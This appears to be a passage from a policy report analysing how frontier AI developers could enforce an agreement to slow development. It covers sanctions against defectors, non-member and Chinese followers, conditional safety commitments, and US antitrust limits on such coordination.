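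Farrell and Maskin say that their results extend to groups of more than two, but they doubt that their definitions suit such groups, because some members could make a separate deal. A defector among ten developers might offer two of the others access to its new model in return for not punishing it. With only two developers, any deal includes the whole group.

### Singling out the defector

Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012) describe a "stick and carrot" scheme in which firms punish a defection together by flooding the market for one period, then cooperate again. If a firm refuses to take part, the punishment starts over. In long market experiments by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, players learned to match one another's output. Quick matching made defection unprofitable, and when a player returned to cooperation, the others did too. Matching seems safer for AI developers than a burst of all-out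 racing, since rivals would exceed a limit by no more than the defector had.

Both methods still hurt everyone. *Institutional authority and collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014) explains that firms cannot direct a lower price or higher output at one rival, even when they all know who cheated. If a race harms every developer equally, innocent members bear two thirds of the total harm in a group of three and nine tenths in a group of ten.

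Larger groups have an advantage with targeted penalties because more rivals can impose them. In the price model, a defector's extra gain is *n* − 1 times its usual profit, and it has *n* − 1 rivals. If each rival could impose a loss equal to one period of the defector's usual profit, the losses would cancel the gain in a group of any size, ignoring the delay. But each rival might leave punishment to the others. If only half took part, each would have to impose twice the loss.

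Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, ran experimental markets in which two, four, six or eight firms chose how much to produce. In some markets, players could punish a particular firm. Hanaki and Masiliūnas note that without this targeted punishment, smaller groups colluded more, which is the usual finding. Targeted punishment increased collusion at every group size, and among markets with more than two firms, the increase was larger when there were more competitors. Roux and Thöni say this suggests a reversal of the usual view that collusion is easier with fewer firms.

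This is the best experimental evidence that a large group need not be at a disadvantage. But a stronger effect does not necessarily mean that markets with eight firms ended up with more collusion than markets with four, since larger markets normally start with less collusion and have more room for it to increase. The experiment also gave players a way to punish a single firm, which AI developers would have to create themselves.

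Punished firms may also retaliate. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) summarises earlier evidence that the benefits of letting people punish one another can outweigh the costs if the game lasts long enough and nobody can take revenge. A frontier developer has many ways to take revenge on a rival, such as hiring its staff or cutting prices. Revenge would be harder if an independent body imposed the penalty under rules that every member had accepted in advance.

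Real cartels have found ways to punish individual members who defect. *Hit where it hurts* (Bhaskarabhatla, Chatterjee and Karreman, 2016) examines a large retailers' cartel that organised supply embargoes against defectors, choosing the region or product where an embargo would do each one the most damage. The cartel also disciplined suppliers who broke its rules by refusing to sell their goods.

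### Sanctions open to AI developers

AI developers could use several targeted sanctions against a defector, but many of these sanctions depend on people outside the agreement. Rivals that jointly cut off a competitor also risk violating competition law. The table gives a rough assessment of each sanction.

| Sanction | Who must act | Effect of having more members | Risk of an unlawful boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
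| Publicity | One evaluator, employee or rival | Small | Low if the claims are accurate |
| Loss of staff and customers | Employees and buyers, each deciding alone | Helps, because they have more alternatives | Low unless rivals organise it |
| Exclusion from shared information or a standards body | The other members or the body | Raises the cost of exclusion but makes agreeing on it harder | Substantial, especially if buyers require membership |
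| Contract penalties | An auditor, then a trustee or court | Makes deposits harder to afford | Low, but the underlying agreement must be lawful |
| Withholding chips or cloud service | Suppliers | Small, since the number of suppliers matters more | High if rivals arrange it |
| Report to a regulator | Anyone with evidence, then the regulator | Small | Low |

Rivals can publicize a breach with little effort, and most of their other sanctions depend on publicity. But the threat to a developer's reputation may not be enough to deter defection, as the chemical industry found with Responsible Care. A confirmed breach of a precise limit would at least be easier for the public to understand than a poor pollution record.

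Researchers who object to a breach can resign, and a developer may find them harder to replace than lost money. But the first to leave are likely to be those who care most about safety, so the defector could become more reckless. Customers may put even less pressure on it, because breaking a pacing agreement may have given it the best model on the market.

A developer excluded from the group loses the benefits of membership. If every member shares warnings of equal value, it loses more in a larger group, because it stops receiving warnings from nine others in a group of ten but only two in a group of three. But a developer that no longer hears about dangerous failures is more likely to repeat them, which hurts everyone. A standards body could avoid this by withdrawing accreditation and voting rights while still sending urgent warnings.

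Contract penalties come closest to Farrell and Maskin's solution. Each member could leave a deposit with a trustee, who would divide it among the others if an auditor confirmed that the member had broken the agreement. The innocent members would gain from the punishment, so they would have no reason to forgive the breach. But they would also be tempted to make false accusations, so the auditor would need to be independent. If each quarterly inspection had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest developer would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one wrongful finding each year, so members would also need a right of appeal.

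In the price model, a deposit large enough to cancel a developer's one-period gain from defecting is 67 per cent of the industry's profit for that period with three developers and 90 per cent with ten. That increase is modest, but each company's share of the profit is smaller in the larger group, so each of three equal developers would have to set aside two periods of its own profit, while each of ten would have to set aside nine. American courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the likely harm.

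Withholding computing power could do far more damage to a defector. A cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, whereas a chip-maker can only stop future deliveries. If a developer's stock of chips would otherwise double every year, a six-month embargo would leave it with about 29 per cent less computing power than it had planned. A supplier would lose revenue by taking part, so it would probably do so only if a legal order or contract required it. Some suppliers, such as Google, also have interests of their own because they compete with developers that buy their cloud computing.

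One advantage of a regulator's penalty is that members cannot agree among themselves to waive it. But the regulator needs a law that covers the breach and a penalty large enough to deter it. California's SB 53 could cover a pacing commitment that a developer had written into its safety framework, but it caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a breach worth $1 billion. A national regulator may also have no power over a foreign developer.

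### Rewards for staying in

Members of an agreement can also pay each other to comply. The threat of losing that payment deters defection as a penalty would, and the other members usually save money by withholding it. The citric acid cartel's compensation scheme worked similarly.

Developers could go further and pool part of their profits. Suppose they put a share *s* into a common fund and divide the fund equally. In the price model, a defector that takes the whole market must then share part of its gain, and the threshold becomes

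δ ≥ 1 − 1/(*n*(1 − *s*) + *s*).

If half of all profits go into the fund, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.50 for three developers and from 0.90 to 0.82 for ten. This assumes that a defector cannot hide its profits. Pooling would also give every member less reason to compete for customers, which makes it legally risky.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered a different kind of reward. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

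If every developer made this promise and kept it, the leader could slow down near the end without fear that a rival would overtake it. The leader would also have a reason to stay careful, because its rivals would not have to help a reckless project. But each rival would decide for itself whether the leader was careful enough and close enough to success, at the point when that rival had the most to lose by giving up the race. The promise might also intensify the earlier part of the race, since the first developer to get close would win its rivals' help.

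The leader's security also depends on every rival that could overtake it, so the promise protects a leader with one rival much better than a leader with nine.

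## How entrants and non-members weaken an agreement

Penalties deter only developers that have joined an agreement. A developer that never signed can profit from the members' restraint without breaking any promise, and so can a new company that enters because the established ones have slowed down.

### What restraint is worth to an outsider

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, studied what happens when some firms in an industry merge and the rest stay independent. Their reasoning also applies to a cartel whose members never cheat.

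Their example is the earlier quantity model, in which each of *n* equal firms earns 1/(*n* + 1)² when all of them compete. If *k* of them act as one, the market behaves as if it had *n* − *k* + 1 firms, and the members together earn 1/(*n* − *k* + 2)². The agreement pays its members if

(*n* + 1)² > *k*(*n* − *k* + 2)².

Members cut their output to raise the price, but outsiders then produce more, which reverses part of the price increase. The table shows each firm's profit as a multiple of its profit before the agreement.

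| Firms | Each member, if one firm stays out | The firm that stays out | Each firm, if all join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 13.44 | 3.03 |

In an industry of three or four firms, all of them must join for an agreement to be profitable for its members. If four out of five firms join, they only break even, while the fifth quadruples its profit. If nine out of ten join, they gain, but if a second firm stays out, the remaining eight lose about 5 per cent of their profit. An agreement that covers less than 80 per cent of the firms is never profitable for its members.

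So a large group can sustain an agreement with one outsider and a small group can't, but the reward for staying out is much bigger in the large group. In every row of the table, the outsider earns more than it would by joining.

The result depends on how easily outsiders can expand. If the fifth firm couldn't produce more than it did before, the other four would gain 56 per cent instead of breaking even. In an earlier version of the article, *Losses from Merger* (1980), Salant and colleagues note that costs that rise with output may also limit the outsiders' response. A shortage of chips limits an AI developer in roughly the same way. Agreements among some of the firms also do better when firms sell different products and compete on price. The members then always gain, though outsiders gain more.

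Restraint also attracts new firms. In the quantity model, a firm that enters a market with five competing firms earns 1/49. If the five act as a single firm, the entrant earns 1/9, more than five times as much, so it may enter even if entry is expensive.

### Why four are few and six are many

Members do better if they can commit to their output before outsiders choose theirs. In Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973), each firm decides whether to join cartel negotiations without knowing what the others will do. Firms that join can agree to binding production quotas, and every firm sees the quotas before deciding how much to produce.

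If all *n* firms join, they produce 1/2 between them and each earns 1/(4*n*). If one stays out, the others still commit to producing 1/2. The outsider's best response is to produce 1/4, which it sells at a price of 1/4, so it earns 1/16. Staying out is therefore more profitable than joining when there are more than four firms.

In Selten's solution, two, three or four firms always form a cartel. Five do so about 22 per cent of the time, six about 1 per cent, and ten or more less than 0.01 per cent. Large groups fail because too many firms hope that the others will sign. The quotas are binding, so cheating is not the cause.

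The result is harsher because the solution treats all the firms alike. If four of five firms formed a cartel and the fifth stayed out, the four would be slightly better off than in the solution and the fifth much better off. But no firm has more reason than another to join the cartel and accept the smaller gain. AI developers differ in their resources and in how much they worry about safety, so it may be easier to predict which of them would sign an agreement.

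### When outsiders share the safety

A safety agreement gives its members safety as well as profit. In the earlier five-firm example from Salant and colleagues, suppose that restraint by all five would also make each firm safer, by an amount worth *S* times its original profit. An agreement among four cuts total output by half as much as an agreement among five, so suppose it brings half as much safety.

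Each of four members then gets 1 + *S*/2, and the outsider gets 4 + *S*/2. If all five join, each gets 1.8 + *S*. If *S* is 2, the four members each get twice what they had before, and even an agreement among three is worth having. But the fifth firm gets 5 by staying out and only 3.8 by joining. It joins willingly only if *S* is at least 4.4.

The fifth firm has a stronger reason to join if it could undo all the safety by itself, for instance by releasing a dangerous capability that the others had withheld. Staying out is then worth 4, so it joins if *S* is at least 2.2. These calculations assume that members hold back as much as an ordinary cartel would. Members that valued safety would probably hold back more, leaving the outsider even more business.

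Environmental treaties have a similar weakness, because countries benefit from cleaner air whether or not they paid for it, and no court can make them sign. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked version of his model. Each unit of pollution that any country removes is worth *w* to every country, and removing *q* units costs a country *cq*²/2. A country acting alone removes *w*/*c*. If *k* countries sign a treaty and take account of the benefit to one another, each removes *kw*/*c*. A signatory prefers to stay in the treaty only if

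(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0,

so the treaty can have at most three members.

In the FAO's example with ten countries, each gets 3,800 without a treaty. If three sign, each of them gets 4,600 and each of the other seven gets 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. If all ten signed, each would get 20,000. The three-country treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

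The limit of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits, and under other assumptions the stable number ranges from none to all. But in these models, large groups cooperate fully only when there is little to gain. In another of the FAO's examples, rich countries pay poorer ones to protect wildlife, and the agreement must hold despite the temptation to forgive defectors. At most three countries can sustain full cooperation when the potential gain is 182, seven when it is 12.4 and 23 when it is 0.2.

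*A Theory of International Co-operation* concludes that three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 can cooperate on others. By the same reasoning, ten AI developers could more easily agree to share warnings than to pause development.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Most developers outside a pacing agreement are behind its members, so they need time to take advantage of the members' restraint. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap is wider in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months.

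Estimates for Chinese developers, which make most of the leading open-weight models, are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months in December 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an Epoch AI estimate of seven months and adds about two, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and measures against copying could widen the gap to nine months.

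Sources disagree about the size of this lead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. But *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and argues that the true gap between open and closed models may be almost twice what the public tests show.

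Most of these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the followers may need more or less time than that to reach the leaders' current level. That time is harder to estimate, but it determines how long members can wait without losing their lead.

It costs much less to follow the leading AI developers than to lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model that alarmed investors in January 2025 for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions, though its figure left out earlier research and experiments. Overtaking the leaders would cost far more, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. New companies are still entering the field. In October 2026, the American start-up Reflection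 and the chip-maker Nvidia each released an open-weight model for businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

### How copying shortens the lag

Developers behind the leaders can save money by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that this doesn't require access to the better model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Once one Chinese developer has improved its models this way, others can copy the gains from those models.

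ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese copying campaigns in February 2026, and 151 million to a single campaign by Alibaba in September. Anthropic has since hidden its models' full reasoning and says that early evidence suggests this cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But customers who use a model to write software can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes, so copiers can learn from those.

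Followers also learn by hiring staff, hearing gossip and reading public research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible can itself persuade other laboratories to try it.

Leading developers share an interest in making copying harder. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about copying in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If copying becomes harder, an agreement among the leaders can last longer.

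### How long members can hold back

Suppose the members of an agreement have a lead of *L* months and slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed, while outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. If the lead is seven months, they catch up in seven months if members stop completely, 14 if members work at half speed and 28 if they work at three-quarters speed. In each case, the members have delayed their own progress by seven months when the outsiders catch up.

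The lead therefore limits the total delay, however the members spread it out. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei making the same point: he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of seven months is too short for that much delay.

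How much time an agreement's members can spare depends on their lead over the nearest non-member. Meta's best model is level with Anthropic's on one leaderboard, so members of an agreement without Meta might have almost no time to spare, even if Chinese developers were nine months behind.

### Would the followers slow down too?

The calculation assumes that outsiders' speed doesn't depend on the members' progress. If a fraction *a* of that speed instead comes from following the members, and that part falls in proportion when the members slow down, the gap closes more slowly. The members can then delay by *L*/(1 − *a*) months in total. For example, if half of the outsiders' speed comes from following the members, a seven-month lead allows a delay of 14 months.

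ChinaTalk gives some support for a figure of about half. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Copying recovers about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk adds other benefits of following, such as buying training data more cheaply a few months later, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow.

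The leaders would also lose relatively little ground by using less computing power, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead and every doubling adds the same amount, halving the leaders' computing power would shorten their lead by only about three months.

ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink American companies' lead, but probably not eliminate it. If the companies instead kept finished models private for another six months, followers would have to wait six months longer to copy them, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. But delaying releases doesn't slow the companies' internal development of more capable models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that pacing in the United States would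 slow China.

This is a good reason to doubt that China would overtake American companies as soon as those companies slowed down. However, followers could still copy the models that members had already released, so they might catch up about as quickly as before and slow down only when they tried to go further. The estimates of how much copying helps also rest on little evidence. The argument applies mainly to followers that are short of chips, and it is much weaker for a non-member such as Meta, which can afford its own chips.

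Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead seems too small, estimating the lead more accurately won't make members more willing to wait.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have responded to the risk from outsiders by making their promises conditional. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did so, but it set further conditions, which Felstead quotes. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. These conditions would be hard for a purely American agreement to meet.

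Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required for its more capable models, originally committed the company to stop development if those safeguards weren't ready, even if competitors continued. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened this commitment so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

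Other developers' policies contain similar conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

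There is a sound argument for clauses that let members relax their safeguards when an outsider releases a dangerous system, because one company's restraint protects the public much less if the capability is already available elsewhere. But these clauses also allow one careless developer to trigger weaker safeguards at every other company. If each outsider has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does rises from 10 per cent with one outsider to 41 per cent with five.

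A promise to slow down if others do has a different weakness. If every developer makes this promise, they can all keep it without any of them slowing down. For a slowdown to happen, one developer has to go first, or they all have to start together.

### Minimum participation rules

Under a minimum participation rule, an agreement takes effect only when enough developers have joined. This lets them start together and can remove the reward for staying out. In the example with five firms and no safety benefit, the fifth firm gets 4 as an outsider and 1.8 as a member, so it prefers to stay out. If the agreement requires all five, staying out leaves every firm with 1, so the fifth firm joins.

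The rule works only if the others would really abandon the agreement. In the FAO's example, nine countries would get 16,600 each if they went ahead without the tenth, but only 3,800 if they gave up. The tenth would get 32,600 as an outsider and 20,000 as a member, so it will refuse to sign if it expects them to go ahead.

A shared safety benefit makes it harder to believe that members would cancel the agreement if one firm stayed out. If the firms care only about profit, four of the five lose nothing by cancelling, because they only break even without the fifth. If *S* is 2, cancelling halves what each of the four gets. The more members value safety, the more tempted they are to go ahead without the last firm, and the less reason that firm has to join. A contract that ends automatically would help, but only if the members couldn't sign another one.

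A rule that every developer must join gives each one a veto. If each is independently 90 per cent likely to join, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent in a group of three but only 35 per cent in a group of ten. Requiring only nine of the ten raises the chance to 74 per cent, but allows one developer to stay out.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States refused to ratify, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position until it ratified in 2004. The International Plant Protection Convention had 81 signatories and no such minimum, and FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* calls it weaker than regional agreements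 on the same subject.

The number of members is a poor measure of whether a pacing agreement includes the most important developers. Ten companies could satisfy a minimum-membership rule while the second-best developer stayed out. A better rule would require every developer within, say, six months of the frontier to join, though someone would have to measure how far behind each developer was. The rule could also cover any company that came that close later.

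Members might accept a pause more readily if they could resume development when an outsider got too close. If they led by seven months and could resume once an outsider was within two months, the agreement would delay them by at most five months, provided the outsider kept its normal speed.

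## What competition law allows rivals to agree

An agreement that dealt with both cheats and outsiders could still be illegal. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly limiting what they sell, which is what members of a pacing agreement would do. American law matters most because Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are American companies, but European law also applies to what they sell in Europe.

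### The two American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court has long read the section to ban only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable. One is the per se rule, under which they condemn certain agreements without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The rule covers agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a 2022 appeal in which the judges held that even considering the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme would have been a legal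 error.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. In the version the Supreme Court used in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. If the defendant then shows a benefit to competition, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it.

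A restraint that would normally be illegal per se can qualify for the rule of reason if it is part of a real and useful joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. For example, two companies that run a laboratory together may need to promise not to pass its results to outsiders. A restraint without such a project is called a "naked" restraint.

The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice of legal test will decide whether any pacing agreement is lawful. It contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge made a similar point in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He thought developers had made their position harder to defend by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint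 safety protocols and treated later releases as a side effect.

Better wording in the agreement won't help justify a delay that the joint project doesn't need. Suppose three developers build a safety test that takes two months to run. They could plausibly argue that the test is pointless unless each promises not to release a model until it passes. It would be much harder to argue that the test requires all three to stop training larger models for a year.

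The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases, though only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the damage the whole group causes, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a member who pays can't make the others contribute.

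A member's possible liability grows with the group because customers could collect all of the damages from one member. If an illegal pause cost each developer's customers $100 million, the trebled damages would be $900 million for a group of three and $3 billion for a group of ten. The loss would be hard to prove, however, because the customers would have to show what models they would have had without the pause.

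### Why a pause looks like a limit on output

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a plan by the governing body of American college sport to limit how many football games its members could televise. The Court said that agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, because they are so likely to harm competition. A coordinated pause in AI development would be an agreement between rivals to limit output.

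The Court nevertheless judged the football plan under the rule of reason. College teams can't play one another unless they agree on matters such as the size of the field and the number of players, so their product depends on some cooperation. The association still lost, because its plan had raised prices and reduced the number of games on television.

AI developers don't need their rivals' consent to sell a model, so the comparison with sport is weak. But they could argue that safe models will not be available while everyone is racing, so safety requires cooperation as much as football does. Felstead thinks this kind of argument might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason to a pause triggered by an independent auditor. He also notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement, as is the case with AI pauses.

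### Whether safety counts as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It accepted that competition might occasionally have bad results, but held that Congress had chosen competition and that courts could not reopen the question.

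*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) applied this ruling to AI developers but added that not all cooperation between them would be illegal. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an unnamed antitrust expert said the ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing lost competition against safety. This expert feared that if safety could justify a restraint, companies would cite many other social goals too. Another expert said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppressed competition.

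Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But the engineers could have made a similar argument about third parties, since a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer, and the Court still rejected their defence. The scale of the danger is a better ground for distinguishing AI, although the Court did not say that a large enough danger would change the answer.

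Another defense of safety agreements applies even if only competition counts. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Suppose a pause would reduce the industry's output by half a year's worth and a catastrophe would reduce it by ten years' worth. The pause would then increase expected output if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points.

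This argument avoids the problem that defeated the engineers, because a court could accept it without putting safety ahead of competition. But the developers would have to prove the 5 points, and nobody has a reliable way to measure them. The plaintiff could reply that longer testing would reduce the danger as much as a pause. The developers would also need a joint project that required the pause, because without one the court might apply the per se rule and never consider the calculation.

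### Standards set by a profession

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes that a professional body, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members from building unsafe AI. Some Supreme Court opinions have allowed courts to apply the rule of reason to professional standards that would otherwise be illegal per se. The paper gives three conditions for this treatment: a professional body must issue the standard, the standard must not directly affect price or output, and it must be meant to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work.

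The engineers' ban on competitive bidding came from a professional society, but it directly affected price. The same society has a code requiring engineers to put public safety first, and Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites that code as an example of an enforceable safety standard.

A ban on unsafe AI would have the most trouble meeting the condition on output, because it would stop companies from producing some models. A rule against training a model without specified safeguards would be easier to defend than a limit on how capable the model could be. The paper claims only that there is a plausible argument for using the rule of reason, not that the standard would survive that test.

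A professional standard would also require cooperation from thousands of engineers instead of a few companies. By Olson's reasoning, a group that large needs rewards or penalties aimed at individuals, and expulsion is the obvious penalty. But while doctors can't practise without a licence, AI engineers don't need one, so a developer could hire those who had been expelled or had never joined.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

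In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of a scheme in which, when one developer's model fails a safety test, other developers stop work on similar models. The table's legal ratings follow Felstead's analysis, and its effectiveness ratings are rough judgments.

| Version | What binds a developer | Likely effectiveness | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only public pressure | Low, since each may doubt that the others will stop | Low |
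| Shared auditor | A separate contract with the auditor | Moderate, and higher if the auditor has good access | Substantial |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High if the penalties are enforceable | Very high |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | High for every developer within its reach | None for obeying it |

When developers share an auditor, each contracts with the auditor and promises nothing directly to the others. But when one developer's model fails, the others have to stop work, so the contracts together have much the same effect as an agreement between rivals. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would make the arrangement easier to defend, because members would find it harder to use for commercial ends.

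A court could find that developers agreed with one another even if they signed separate contracts. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter naming all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that the distributors had conspired, because each knew the plan involved the others and went along with it. A developer that signed with an auditor because it knew its rivals were signing might be in a similar position.

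Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause effective also help prove an illegal agreement. Members need firm commitments, duties to notify one another, inspections and consequences for defection, and each of these leaves a record of what they agreed. Cartels with active trade associations faced the same trade-off.

If a pacing agreement had written limits, an auditor and deposits, a plaintiff could easily prove that it existed. A court that found the agreement illegal would also refuse to enforce its penalties. The members could then deter violations only by threatening to race, a threat they may not want to carry out. Vaguer promises would reduce the legal risk but give each member less reason to trust the others.

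An open record can also help the members if it shows that a pause was short, responded to a specific danger and ended when the danger had passed. Such evidence would be useful under the rule of reason, but a court that applied the per se rule would ignore it.

### Restraint without an agreement

A developer that decides by itself to slow down doesn't violate section 1, even if its rivals do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. A developer may therefore watch its rivals, conclude that they will delay their next models if it delays its own, and then do so. The subscribers who sued four developers over a slowdown in September 2026 also accept that each company may slow down alone, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

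Only a small group could rely on watching each other instead of making an agreement. In the market experiments, groups of four or more rarely held back unless they could talk and make agreements, which section 1 restricts. Two leading developers might therefore be able to hold back lawfully by watching each other, while ten might need an agreement that could be illegal.

Silent restraint would be of limited use even to two developers. Without talking, they couldn't agree on what counted as a dangerous capability, appoint a joint inspector or settle a dispute about a suspicious release. They would also see little of each other's work before release. Each could show the other more by admitting embedded evaluators and letting them publish their findings. Holland & Knight points out that a company can do this without coordinating with its competitors.

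Publicly promising to slow down if others do carries more legal risk than staying silent. The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even when no rival accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would end a price war with its only rival. A developer that calls for more caution across the industry takes much less legal risk than one that offers named rivals precise terms for a pause.

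In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to success and to assist it instead. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival could hardly receive help without consenting to it. That consent can turn the unilateral commitment into an agreement, which Felstead thinks might count as an agreement to restrict output.

### Protection for research and standards

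The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research without exempting it from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of three times that amount. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks the Act would probably protect developers that designed safety tests together.

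The Act would not protect a typical pacing agreement, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members may market or supply, as well as most limits on their other research. Felstead proposes an amendment to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, under a process that outsiders could review. The Act's main protection also requires a contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that researchers who have found an urgent problem may need to call their counterparts at another company before anyone can draw up a contract.

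Standards bodies get similar protection if they are open, balance the interests of those affected and work by consensus. A body that three developers run for their own benefit might therefore not qualify. Even if it did, a plaintiff could still sue the developers, because the protection covers the body but not the companies that take part.

The Justice Department and the FTC once offered broader reassurance. Their guidelines of 2000 described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would ordinarily not challenge. One covered rivals with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. The other covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Neither zone applied to agreements that were illegal per se.

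These zones suited markets with many competitors. In a market of ten equal firms, only two could have joined a collaboration under the 20 per cent limit. If each frontier developer counted as one research effort, five out of eight could have worked together under the research rule, but if there were only four developers, no two could have. A pacing agreement needs to include every frontier developer, so it would have failed both tests however many developers there were.

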